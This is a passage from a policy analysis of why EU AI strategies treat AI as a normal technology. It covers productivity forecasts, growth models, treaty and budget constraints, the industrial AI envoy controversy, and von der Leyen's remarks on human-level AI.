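The formula doesn't specify a time period, so the forecaster has to choose one. Acemoglu spreads his gain over ten years, while Misch and colleagues spread theirs over five. Their annual figure is about 0.2 points, more than three times Acemoglu's, and the shorter period alone accounts for a factor of two. They chose five years because they thought that beyond that point AI could have transformational effects that the model cannot capture, and that its capabilities would probably not stay constant.

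They also estimated that the AI Act, privacy law and professional licensing rules could together reduce the gain by over 30%. That estimate assumes, for illustration, that the rules halve what AI can do in the affected work, so it isn't a strong argument for deregulation. Even if the estimate is right, the loss is around 0.07 percentage points of growth a year.

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a newer estimate in March 2026 in *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026), a speech by a member of its executive board. AI would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth if it spreads as slowly as earlier technologies, and 0.3 to 0.4 points if it spreads faster. ECB staff assumed that 40% to 50% of the economy is exposed to AI, rising by ten points in some scenarios, and that AI raises productivity in exposed tasks by 40%. In the slow case, 40% of employees use it after ten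 years. Multiplying 40% exposure by the 40% productivity gain and 40% adoption gives 6.4% over the decade, about three times the ECB's slow result, so its staff evidently made further downward adjustments.

In the ECB's faster scenario, the euro area would be about 4% more productive after a decade than it would have been without AI. Reuters' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026) reported this ten-year total as a lift to productivity growth of more than 4 percentage points, which readers could mistake for annual growth of 5%.

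In *Miracle or Myth* (2024), OECD economists modelled each sector separately and estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in labour productivity (output per worker or hour). The second range is higher because firms also invest more when technology improves. Headline forecasts differ partly because some measure TFP and others measure labour productivity.

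Filippucci, Gal and colleagues in the OECD group later extended their work to the G7 countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*. They assumed a 30% gain wherever firms use AI for suitable tasks, which range from about 10% of the work in some manual sectors to 80% in some office-based ones. They modelled slow adoption on electricity, medium adoption on computers and the internet, and fast adoption on mobile phones. They estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in Britain and the United States, but only 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan, which have less finance and software and more manufacturing.

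Aghion and Bunel first estimated AI's effect on productivity growth by comparing it with earlier technologies. European productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s, as factories reorganised around electric motors, and American growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. They also used Acemoglu's formula with their own assumptions, which were that AI could affect 60% of tasks, that using it would be profitable in half of those, that it would cut labour costs by 40%, and that the labour share was 57%. This gives a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, within a full range of 0.07 to 1.24.

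| Estimate | Place | Tasks exposed to AI | Share of those where firms use it | Saving or gain per task | Added growth, points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | United States | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.07 |
| Misch and colleagues | 31 European countries | Varies by country | 18% on average | As Acemoglu | 0.2, for five years |
| Lane, slow adoption | Euro area | 40–60% | 40% of employees after ten years | 40%, before discounts | 0.2 |
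| Lane, fast adoption | Euro area | 40–60% | Higher and earlier | 40%, before discounts | 0.3–0.4 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | G7 | 10–80%, by sector | 15–60% of firms by 2034 | 30% | 0.2–1.3 (labour productivity) |
| Aghion and Bunel, formula | Advanced economies | 60% | 50% | 22.8% | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, history | Europe and United States | Not used | Not used | Not used | 0.8–1.3 |

Aghion and Bunel's result from the formula is about ten times Acemoglu's. Exposure accounts for a factor of three, profitability for a little over two, and the saving per task for about one and a half. The exposure figures differ partly because they define exposure differently. Acemoglu's is based on whether a language model could greatly shorten each task, while the 60% figure is based on how far AI overlaps with the abilities that a job requires. AI may be relevant to 60% of work without being able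 to do 60% of it, so 60% is probably too high for the AI of 2024. Neither figure is a forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2034.

Some direct evidence also supports these forecasts. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, studied more than 12,000 firms and found that adopting AI raised labour productivity in EU firms by 4%. To separate the effect of AI from the tendency of good firms to adopt it early, they assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms. If every firm in Europe gained 4% over ten years, growth would rise by about 0.4 points a year, well within the official range. But their data predate the AI agents of late 2026, so the study supports the forecasts better for older AI than for current systems.

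### How the estimates reach policy documents

The IMF's estimate has reached EU policymakers most clearly. *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), a background note for the EU finance ministers' meeting in Dublin in September 2026, put the likely gain for Europe at around 1% over five years, citing Misch and colleagues. It added that longer-term estimates are typically larger and very uncertain. In a scenario of high productivity growth, also from IMF research, world output would be close to 4% higher after ten years.

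The note's advice fits an effect of that size. According to the note, AI "sharpens the urgency of existing priorities", above all completing the EU's single market and carrying out reforms that economists already recommended. The note also covers retraining, electricity grids, taxes that favour machines over workers, and what would happen if Europe lost access to foreign models. These are sensible subjects, but a forecast that AI will add 1% in five years gives ministers little reason to ask for a different kind of plan.

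Aghion's 2024 commission in France used the comparison with electricity and computers, and so arrived at a higher figure of up to 1.3 points a year. Poland's figure of up to 2.65 points was higher than any estimate in the table, but even that led only to the usual measures. Small forecasts are therefore not the only reason governments treat AI as a normal technology.

### If AI could do most cognitive tasks

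The formula can give much larger answers. Suppose that cognitive tasks make up 60% of the economy, that firms use AI for 80% of them, and that it cuts labour costs in those tasks by 80%. With a labour share of 57%, the gain is 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.57, or about 22%. Spread over ten years, this adds 2 percentage points to annual growth, roughly thirty times Acemoglu's figure and enough to more than double the EU's growth rate.

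Now suppose that AI does all of those tasks and their labour cost falls to zero. The formula gives 34%, but it is no longer accurate for changes this large, because an economy that can make the same goods for 34% less can use the savings to make more. If all production expanded in proportion, output would rise to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.34) times its original level, an increase of about 52%. That is a little over 4% a year over a decade, or almost 9% a year over five years. The extra growth would then stop, because there would be no labour costs left to save on those tasks.

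An economist can make the extreme assumption that AI does all cognitive work for free and still forecast growth far below 30% a year, because the method limits how high the estimate can go.

Forecast growth is modest partly because the calculation assumes a fixed list of tasks. It includes savings on work people already do but leaves out industries that don't exist yet. Each saving also happens only once, so Aghion and Bunel call the extra growth transitory. Once the whole economy has adopted AI, productivity is higher but grows at its old rate again.

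The most important omission is AI's effect on research. If AI makes scientists and engineers more productive, technology improves faster, and the gains continue even after businesses have finished adopting AI. Misch and colleagues state that their model is unsuitable for estimating faster scientific discovery. Aghion and Bunel also leave out the automation of idea generation, and say their result may therefore be a lower bound.

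*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mainly objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but excludes the most important channels at the start. It argues that even a modest change, such as research relying more on computing power, could double productivity growth. Acemoglu did address this point, but he thought AI was unlikely to transform science on a large scale within ten years. The formula provides no evidence for this forecast about AI.

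European officials know that AI could affect growth more than their forecasts show. Lane told his audience that AI could raise the growth rate of productive capacity as well as its level. He described optimistic scenarios in which computing power generates most of the economy's value, said that the debate would not be settled for a long time, and turned to the shorter run. In a chapter of the Commission's quarterly report on the euro area, Pinelli (2026) wrote that automating innovation "would shift growth trend permanently".

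### Models in which growth can explode

Economists have other models for the larger possibility, and the simplest version needs only a small change to the standard description of an economy. In that description, output depends on technology (A), machines and buildings (K), and labour (L):

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%, because each worker has more equipment than they can use well. This is why rich countries can't grow fast just by investing more.

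Now let machines do everything that workers do. More machines then also mean more labour, so doubling them doubles output:

output = A × K

growth = share of output reinvested × A − share of machines that wear out each year

Here A is the yearly output from one euro's worth of machines. If A is a third of a euro, the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year, growth is about 3%. Replacing all human labour therefore doesn't by itself cause explosive growth. Growth depends on how quickly machines can produce enough to cover the cost of building more machines. If each machine produced output worth its full price every year, half of output went into new machines, and a fifth of machines wore out each year, growth would be 0.5 × 1 − 0.2, or 30%.

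Research adds a second feedback. A common way to write it is:

growth rate of technology = constant × research effort ÷ A^β

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in productivity growth. They estimated β at about three for the whole economy, so research effort has to grow by about 3% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year. The number of human researchers can't grow at that rate forever.

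AI researchers could multiply much faster. With a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good can do twice as much research, so research effort rises in proportion to A, the quality of AI software. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(1−β). Each doubling of software quality makes further progress 41% faster if β is 0.5, but half as fast if β is two. Estimates of β tend to be lower for software than for the economy as a whole, but they are too uncertain to show whether it is below one, so that progress accelerates, or above one, so that it slows down.

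When machines can also build machines, growth can accelerate even if β is above one. Better technology raises each machine's output, the extra output is used to build more machines, and some of those do research. The equations put no limit on this process, but in practice energy, materials or something else would eventually run short, and the models provide little information about when.

Aghion had worked through models of this kind with Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, years before he advised the French government. He therefore knew the alternative when he formed his moderate expectations for France. The paper also contains the main argument against that alternative.

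### The tasks that AI cannot do

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. Because musicians' wages rise along with wages in the rest of the economy, concerts become relatively more expensive. Activities whose productivity rises quickly become cheaper and take up a smaller share of spending, so overall growth depends increasingly on the activities that improve slowly. Charles Jones makes a similar point about "weak links" in the chain of production. Because the steps can't replace one another, improving the strong ones helps less and less.

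In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 do cognitive tasks, 40 do physical tasks, and every product needs both in that proportion. AI then takes over all the cognitive tasks at no cost. If the 60 displaced workers can't do physical work, they become unemployed and output stays the same, because the other 40 were already fully occupied. If all 60 retrain perfectly, 100 people do the physical work that 40 did before, and output rises to two and a half times its old level. Output can't rise further until physical work becomes more productive.

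The argument applies to research too. Aghion and Bunel mention GNoME, an AI system that suggested new materials. They write that identifying several million candidates is not enough, since somebody still has to test them in experiments. If analysis and laboratory work each take half of a research project's time, instant analysis makes the project only twice as fast.

History mostly supports this objection. Computing has become far cheaper since the 1950s, yet as Aghion and Bunel note, growth in developed countries has fallen sharply since the early 2000s. They also discuss other explanations for the slowdown, including poor measurement and weak competition among technology companies, but an abundance of one input clearly didn't bring rapid growth to the rest of the economy.

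Believers in explosive growth can answer that the share of tasks left to people could fall below 40%. In the example, output is one divided by that share, so it is ten times the original when people do 10% of the tasks and a hundred times when they do 1%. Growth of 30% a year requires the human share to shrink by about 23% each year, which would take it from 40% to 4% in just under nine years. Such a fall would require capable robots as well as software. This condition is demanding, but it is specific enough for statisticians to monitor.

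They can also dispute the assumption of fixed proportions. A laboratory with excellent simulations may need fewer experiments, and a household may buy less of what stays expensive. The weak links matter less if such substitution is easy. Economists have measured it for past technologies, but nobody knows how well those measurements apply to AI that can redesign the production process.

I find the objection stronger against 30% growth than as a defence of the official numbers.

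In the example, full retraining over ten years gives growth of almost 10% a year, more than twenty times what the ECB adds for fast adoption. Even with many bottlenecks, outcomes could differ greatly from the forecasts if AI took over most cognitive work.

### What modest forecasts imply about AGI

None of the official estimates includes a probability that AGI will arrive. Filippucci and colleagues mention an AGI "revolution" as one possible future, but base their figures on the language models of 2023. Their more optimistic scenarios add software built on top of those models. Misch and colleagues hold AI's capabilities constant. A forecast of 0.2 points a year can't count as evidence that AGI is unlikely, because the economists assumed AI without AGI when they calculated it.

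The forecasts support the narrower conclusion that Europe should expect a useful gain, but not one that solves its growth problem, if AI remains roughly what it was when the economists chose their inputs and firms use it to do existing work more cheaply. This may well be the best central assumption for a budget that runs to 2028, even for an official who takes AGI seriously, because new data centres, robots and working practices take time to put in place.

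The modest forecast is a poorer guide to the 2030s. A one-in-ten chance that AI will add 3 percentage points a year to growth in that decade, far short of explosive growth, raises the average forecast by 0.3 points, as much as the lower end of the ECB's fast scenario. A finance ministry would also need to know what would happen to wages and tax revenue in that case, which a single productivity figure doesn't show.

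## How legal powers, budgets and industry advice shape the strategies

The Commission would have no power to change income tax or direct an intelligence service even if its economists forecast growth of 10% a year. Officials mostly write strategies about what their own institution can do, with money it already has, after hearing from people it already deals with. These habits favour a text about adoption, whatever the officials privately expect from AI. Some of this influence is visible in the finished documents, where a treaty article or a spending programme reappears. The rest is inference worth checking against governments that faced similar constraints.

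### What the treaties allow the EU to do

The EU may act only where its treaties give it the power to. No treaty article is about AI, so officials base AI policy on articles written for other purposes. Article 4(2) below is from the Treaty on European Union, and the others are from the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

| Subject | Article | What the EU can do | Consequence for AI policy |
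| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single market | 114 | Replace differing national rules with common ones | The main legal basis of the AI Act |
| Industry | 173 | Support competitiveness, without harmonising national laws | Funding for chips and industrial technology |
| Research | 179–190 | Fund research and set up joint bodies | Research grants, supercomputers and AI factories |
| Tax | 113, 115 | Harmonise taxes if every government agrees | Any one government can block a common tax on AI profits |
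| Pay | 153(5) | Excluded from the EU's social policy powers | The EU can't set wages if AI pushes them down |
| Health care | 168(7) | Support national systems, which states run | The EU can fund AI screening but can't reorganise hospitals |
| National security | 4(2) | Nothing directly, since it is each state's sole responsibility | The EU can't order intelligence work on foreign AI developers |

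The choice of treaty article matters because the EU's Court of Justice can annul a law that rests on the wrong one. In 2000 it annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising, because the single-market power is not a general power to regulate and parts of the ban did nothing for trade. Lawyers therefore describe a law's purpose in the terms of the article it rests on. The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, rests on the industry and research articles, and its official aim is a competitive and innovative defence industry. The AI Act's first recital likewise begins with improving the single market, before mentioning health, safety and fundamental rights.

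The EU treaties lead lawmakers to treat other concerns as matters of trade and competitiveness. Their effect on strategies is less direct. A strategy published as a Communication needs no legal basis, but it mostly announces laws and programmes that do, so officials probably start with those and adopt their vocabulary.

The treaties do less to explain what the strategies leave out. In March 2025 the Commission published a Preparedness Union Strategy, which covered war, pandemics and disasters and encouraged households to keep enough supplies for 72 hours. Publishing it gave the Commission no power over national defence. The Commission could have written about the arrival of AGI in the same way and left the decisions to national governments.

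National governments have all the powers the Commission lacks, which is a harder problem for the legal explanation. Germany, France and Italy control their own taxes, welfare systems and intelligence services, yet their AI strategies resemble the EU's. If missing powers were the main cause, the national strategies should be noticeably bolder.

The United Kingdom, which left the EU in January 2020, wrote a bolder strategy. In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk from AGI whose goals differ from people's. In November 2023 it hosted the first international summit on AI safety and announced an AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models. The Government Office for Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030, ranging from AI that disappoints to AI that becomes extremely capable.

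Yet Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 is mostly about data centres, skills and adoption, and much of it would fit easily into an EU strategy. Britain differs in having a second set of documents and a second institution, closer to the security services. France has moved some way in this direction. Its institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, set up in early 2025, works under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. The French adoption plan does not mention it.

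Legal powers therefore explain the vocabulary of the EU's strategies well, and they also explain why the Commission says little about taxes, pay and intelligence. They hardly explain why the strategies have no AGI scenario, because the Commission needed no new power to write one.

### A budget older than the technology

The EU plans its spending in a long-term budget, the multiannual financial framework. National governments must approve it unanimously, and the European Parliament must consent. The treaties require it to last at least five years, but governments have chosen seven since the 1990s.

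In May 2018 the Commission proposed the current budget, which covers 2021 to 2027. On 6 June it added the Digital Europe Programme, with money for AI, supercomputers and digital skills. Five days later OpenAI published the first GPT model, which hardly anyone outside the field noticed. The programme eventually included about €2 billion for AI, some of it for test facilities in manufacturing, health, farming and cities. It also funded "digital innovation hubs", local centres that help small companies try out new technology.

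These hubs and test facilities are the best-documented example of a budget shaping a strategy. In its factsheet on the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the European Commission promised to help small companies through hubs specialising in AI, and to get AI to market faster by linking infrastructure, data and testing facilities. Seven years after officials designed these instruments, they were still the obvious ones to use, because they had staff, buildings and a budget until 2027, and were meant to promote adoption.

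The next budget covers 2028 to 2034 and follows a similar timetable:

- In July 2025 the Commission proposed a total of nearly €2 trillion.
- National governments have been negotiating since then, and their leaders set the end of 2026 as the target for a deal.
- That would leave 2027 for Parliament's consent, the laws that govern each programme and the first calls for projects.
- Spending would begin in January 2028 and end in December 2034.

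Officials proposed the budget in 2025, almost nine and a half years before its last day. Negele and colleagues give a range of 2030 to 2040 for AGI, and the first half of that range falls largely within the budget period. Von der Leyen has used the budget cycle to illustrate how quickly expectations about AI changed.

The proposed budget has no separate heading for AI. Most of the money for AI would come from a new European Competitiveness Fund, whose "digital leadership" section would get a little over €50 billion, less than 3% of the whole budget. AI would share that with chips, cloud computing, quantum technology and telecoms networks. More would come from national and regional plans and from Horizon Europe, the research programme, for which the Commission proposed €175 billion across all fields. The €500 billion that von der Leyen mentioned in Dublin is more than nine times the digital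 section, so most of it would have to come from companies and national treasuries.

The fund's name also means that anyone seeking money from it for AI will have to argue that the project makes Europe more competitive. That argument is easy to make for a factory robot and possible for a large language model, but awkward for a study of how governments would cope if human labour lost much of its value.

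Still, the budget is more flexible than its timetable suggests. According to eeNews Europe's *European Commission launches new AI strategies for science and industry*, the Commission aims to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to over €3 billion. Officials can do this because the programme's headings are broad and they decide the details every year or two. Finding new money is harder. In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the Commission asked for €10 billion for strategic technologies. National leaders agreed to €1.5 billion in February 2024, all of it for defence. But they can move quickly once they accept that there is an emergency. In 2020, they agreed within months to borrow €750 billion for pandemic recovery.

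Britain also plans its spending several years ahead, though for shorter periods. In October 2021 its government set departmental budgets up to early 2025, and in April 2023 it still found £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models. Paying a few economists to write an AGI scenario would cost a tiny fraction of that. The budget cycle can explain why old instruments reappear in new strategies and why every project becomes a competitiveness project, but lack of money does not explain why Europe didn't write an AGI scenario.

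### Strong factories and few frontier developers

Europe has many leading makers of machines, cars, medicines and industrial equipment, but very few companies that train frontier models. A strategy about using AI makes the most of this industrial strength and draws less attention to the shortage of frontier developers. The European Commission opens its Apply AI Strategy with this reasoning, presenting AI as an opportunity for productivity, competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Bracy reports in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* that when Snabe delivered his blueprint, von der Leyen said AI was moving off our screens and "into the real world now".

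European industry had been making the same case for some time. *An Ambitious Agenda for European AI* (2025), an industry plan, argued that Europe can't compete in every domain and should match its AI strategy to the strengths of its economy. *Industrial AI as the bridge to Europe's digital future*, an essay by the German electrical and electronics manufacturers' association ZVEI, identified those strengths as engineering knowledge and large stores of industrial data.

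The data argument is the most persuasive part. Language models learned largely from text that anyone could download, but a paper mill's forty years of vibration readings are not online. An AI system that predicts when a bearing will fail needs such readings, along with engineers who know what each failure looked like, and the companies that own the machines have both. If general-purpose models become cheap and interchangeable, more of the profit could go to whoever has the scarce data and the customers.

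Europe doesn't need to own every technology to have influence over it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* calls it economically infeasible to build a domestic alternative to everything, and argues that sovereignty lies in "leverage and choice". Europe's best example of this leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. American AI developers depend on ASML even though it doesn't train large language models. On this view, focusing on industrial AI is a sensible adaptation, and building a European copy of OpenAI would waste money.

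Europe's advantage may be smaller than its manufacturers believe. The Commission acknowledged in the Apply AI Strategy that only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI, despite the strong industrial base. The following year's survey showed faster growth, but only to about 20%. Industrial data, such as a paper mill's readings, is also of limited use while it stays within one company. Data sharing is one of the blueprint's main policy tools, which suggests that much of this data is not yet available to the people who would train models on it.

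Europe's competitors also have factories that can use industrial AI. 凤凰网 reported that uptake of Eigen, Siemens' industrial AI agent, has been strongest in China. This is good for Siemens, but a European company's success with industrial AI need not raise productivity in Europe. The same report described social media users mocking the blueprint and quoted a commentator who said there would be no AI without cheap and plentiful energy, which many European manufacturers lack.

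General models might also take over the specialised work. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg built a language model with 50 billion parameters and trained it partly on its large archive of financial documents. Researchers soon found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on several financial tasks. Factory data may be different, since less of it resembles anything on the internet. But a strategy that relies on specialised models staying ahead of general ones depends on a forecast about AI capabilities, even if policymakers think of it as industrial policy.

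*Applying AI in key European industries* (2025), by the Finnish public fund Sitra, supports specialised AI for European industries but warns of dependence on the AI capabilities of cloud platforms. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, asks whether Europe can reverse its dependence on a few dominant companies at all, and whether good evidence supports the promised benefits of AI. A plan for European frontier models would need that evidence as much as a plan for adoption would.

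Whether the industrial strategy is a realistic adaptation depends mostly on whether European expertise stays scarce. If the best AI model can design the product, run the factory and write the control software, its owner will be able to charge for most of the value of that work, even if Europeans can still buy access to the model.

Working in industry may also affect how fast people expect AI to change things. In *The industrial world is running AI on the wrong clock*, Moffat (2026), who runs an industrial software company, writes that a power plant runs for 40 years and an electricity grid for 50, and that planners should think in decades about the AI they build into them. People who work with such long-lived equipment will find gradual change more natural than people who train models. This could plausibly lead European industry to favour the normal-technology view, though nobody has shown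 that it influenced a particular strategy.

A country that relies heavily on manufacturing can also pursue general-purpose AI models, as South Korea has done. Manufacturing makes up an even larger share of its economy than of Germany's, and in August 2025 its government chose five teams to build national general-purpose models, with the goal of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. But Korea did so largely for competitiveness and independence, so its example doesn't show that such countries also plan for AGI.

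Britain is a poor test of the industrial explanation because it is home to Google DeepMind, whose founders have talked about building AGI since 2010. France fits the explanation less well. It has Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, yet the French strategy still treats AI as a normal technology. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he didn't believe in AGI. A country's strategy may depend as much on what its leading developers expect from AI as on whether it has such developers.

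### Who gives the advice

Outside advice can sometimes be traced directly in EU policy. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compared an EU policy on data centres with an amendment suggested by Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, and found that the Commission had copied the amendment, which kept the energy and water use of individual data centres confidential. No comparable evidence exists that outside advice explains the absence of AGI from EU strategies. AGI was seldom in them to begin with, so lobbyists would have had little reason to ask for its removal.

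Most of the evidence on industry advice is weaker, because it shows only that industry and officials expressed similar views at similar times. BDI and MEDEF, the main German and French employers' federations, called on the EU in *Artificial Intelligence as a driver of transformation in the EU* (2025) to make AI the strategic core of its industrial policy. The Commission published the Apply AI Strategy about two weeks later. Both texts are concerned with competitiveness and sovereignty, but the Commission had announced its strategy in April and had consulted for months, so the federations were probably repeating what officials already believed.

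The appointment of the envoy for industrial AI is better documented. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish executive who had been joint chief executive of the software company SAP and had chaired the supervisory board of Siemens since 2018. His mandate covers data centres, supercomputers, chips, language models, cloud services and the use of AI across industry. He is also meant to help make innovation policy consistent with EU legislation. The Commission justified the choice by citing his wide experience, which it said was "not immediately available to the same extent" among its own staff.

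Critics objected at once, partly because EU negotiators had agreed weeks earlier to exempt much of the AI in industrial machinery from the AI Act, a change Siemens had lobbied for. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament (MEP), told The Next Web that the companies that had fought AI rules would "now get to decide how we are going to integrate AI".

Bertuzzi reports in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that 41 centre-left MEPs, led by the Italian Brando Benifei, submitted a formal question asking the Commission to publish the envoy's mandate, the selection procedure, Snabe's declaration of interests and the full assessment of possible conflicts. They also argued that one established company could not represent all of European industry, including its small firms, start-ups and workers.

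On 10 June four organisations that monitor lobbying and ethics asked for the appointment to be revoked. In The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), they and Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and Transparency International EU gave four reasons:

- Siemens has a large stake in AI and spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels.
- Snabe still owned shares worth over $4 million in C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software to businesses.
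- He sat on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, one of the main subjects of his mandate.
- He also sat on the board of Temasek, an investment fund with holdings in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba.

The Commission had defended the choice when it announced the appointment, before the letter arrived. It said it had assessed Snabe's interests to make sure there was no conflict, and that he would suspend his roles at C3.ai and Google Cloud during his term. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) also reported "specific safeguards" for the time after he leaves, when he could return to industry. Cuomo's *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special* (2026) reported that he could remain chairman of Siemens' supervisory board but would reduce his duties there. A spokesperson declined to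 give further details, citing data protection.

The same spokesperson said Snabe would deal only with innovation and have no part in legislation or regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the mandate, which mentions the EU's legislative framework, or with the blueprint he delivered in November, in which he asked for simpler rules and faster certification. These may be good ideas, but they concern regulation, and Siemens would benefit from them.

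The four organisations received no answer over the summer. On 10 September the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to reply (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, 2026). By November the case concerned the substance of the complaint, including both the alleged conflict of interest and the Commission's openness about it (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026). There is a precedent for a critical finding, as the Ombudsman concluded in 2015 that the Commission had failed to address similar concerns about Edmund Stoiber, a German politician who advised its president at the time.

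Snabe can't have caused a framing that the Commission had been using since 2018. That framing at least partly shaped his appointment, because the Commission created a post for *industrial* AI and then looked for someone who knew industry. His blueprint does resemble the business plan of his company, Siemens, which is betting heavily on industrial AI and on the value of European manufacturing data (*Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*, Forsdick, 2026). But ZVEI, the employers and the Commission held similar views before his appointment, so the text doesn't show how much he added. His reported proposals on tax and the welfare state are harder to attribute to Siemens' interests.

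The dispute over ethics is also largely separate from the question of framing. A manufacturing executive who owned no shares would probably still have written about factories. The four organisations that criticised the adviser wrote about lobbying, weak regulation and the environmental impact of data centres, all of which matter if AI is a normal technology. They did not ask for an adviser who knew about AGI.

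Britain also relied on outsiders with commercial ties, but it chose different ones. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. In June he put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with stakes in AI companies, in charge of the new taskforce on advanced models. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning against a race to "God-like AI". The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute.

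This comparison supports the idea that advisers matter, but Sunak may have chosen Hogarth because he was already worried about AI. British officials had also been in contact for years with university researchers, notably in Oxford and Cambridge, who studied the long-term risks of AI. Developers of frontier models have a commercial reason to describe their products as world-changing, just as Siemens has one to emphasise factories.

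In the EU, too, different advisers have produced a different text. The Commission chose independent experts to lead the drafting of the code of practice on general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who warns that people could lose control of advanced AI. The final version, from July 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to assess that risk. The choice of experts only partly explains this requirement, because the law already required them to address systemic risks. But they worked for the same Commission, under the same treaties and in the same budget period, as the officials who wrote the Apply AI Strategy.

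## What happened when the Commission President spoke of human-level AI

Ursula von der Leyen has gone further in her speeches than the Commission has in its AI strategies. In 2023 she quoted a warning about human extinction, in 2025 she said AI would approach human reasoning within a year, and in 2026 she called for frontier AI development to slow down. Her experience gives some idea of the consequences of making such statements, but it is an imperfect guide because a president can withstand bad press more easily than the official who drafts a strategy.

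### Extinction risk without a date

In September 2023, Commission President von der Leyen gave her State of the Union address, the yearly speech in which she presents her plans to the European Parliament. She quoted a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, and offered AI start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers.

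AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* treats the quotation as a victory for the companies. As recently as 2021, the Commission's documents did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, and critics thought talk of catastrophe drew attention away from existing harms. The criticism did her little damage because she had quoted other people and hadn't said when anything would happen.

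Seven weeks later, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, she was even more cautious. "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason," she said in *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), adding that some people expected them in five years and others did not. She concluded that governments needed independent scientists with the resources to evaluate AI and the freedom to speak about its dangers. She also wanted developers to report serious incidents, as airlines do, and to take on more responsibility as their models became more capable.

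### One sentence in a budget speech

In February 2025, von der Leyen was still reporting other people's expectations. "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time," she said in Paris (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). Most of the speech was about bringing AI into European industry, which she said should be Europe's focus.

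By 20 May, Commission President von der Leyen was saying "we" instead of "some". In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that when governments negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

When the Commission President spoke of human-level AI, she was arguing for a more flexible budget. Officials had designed the existing budget in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90% of the money from the start, while the flexible part was worth less than 4%. AI was her first example of why this no longer worked, and floods and heatwaves were her second. Her argument required only that expectations had changed a great deal since 2020, even if the date for human-level AI was wrong. Euronews (2025) reported that in July the Commission proposed a budget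 with 16 programmes instead of 52 and left some of the money unallocated.

As a plan for human-level AI, though, the speech made little sense. The new budget starts in January 2028, so if AI approached human reasoning in 2026, the flexible money would arrive more than a year late. The Commission President also did not say what to spend it on in that case.

Her comparison probably also exaggerated how far expectations had moved. Dates around the middle of the century usually come from surveys about machines that outperform people at *every* task. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave this an even chance by 2061, and those surveyed in 2023 by 2047. Approaching human reasoning is a much easier milestone to reach, so part of the jump from 2050 to 2026 came from comparing two different milestones.

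### The scientists' letter

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, made a freedom of information request to find out what the prediction was based on. According to Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, the Commission eventually supplied statements by three chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

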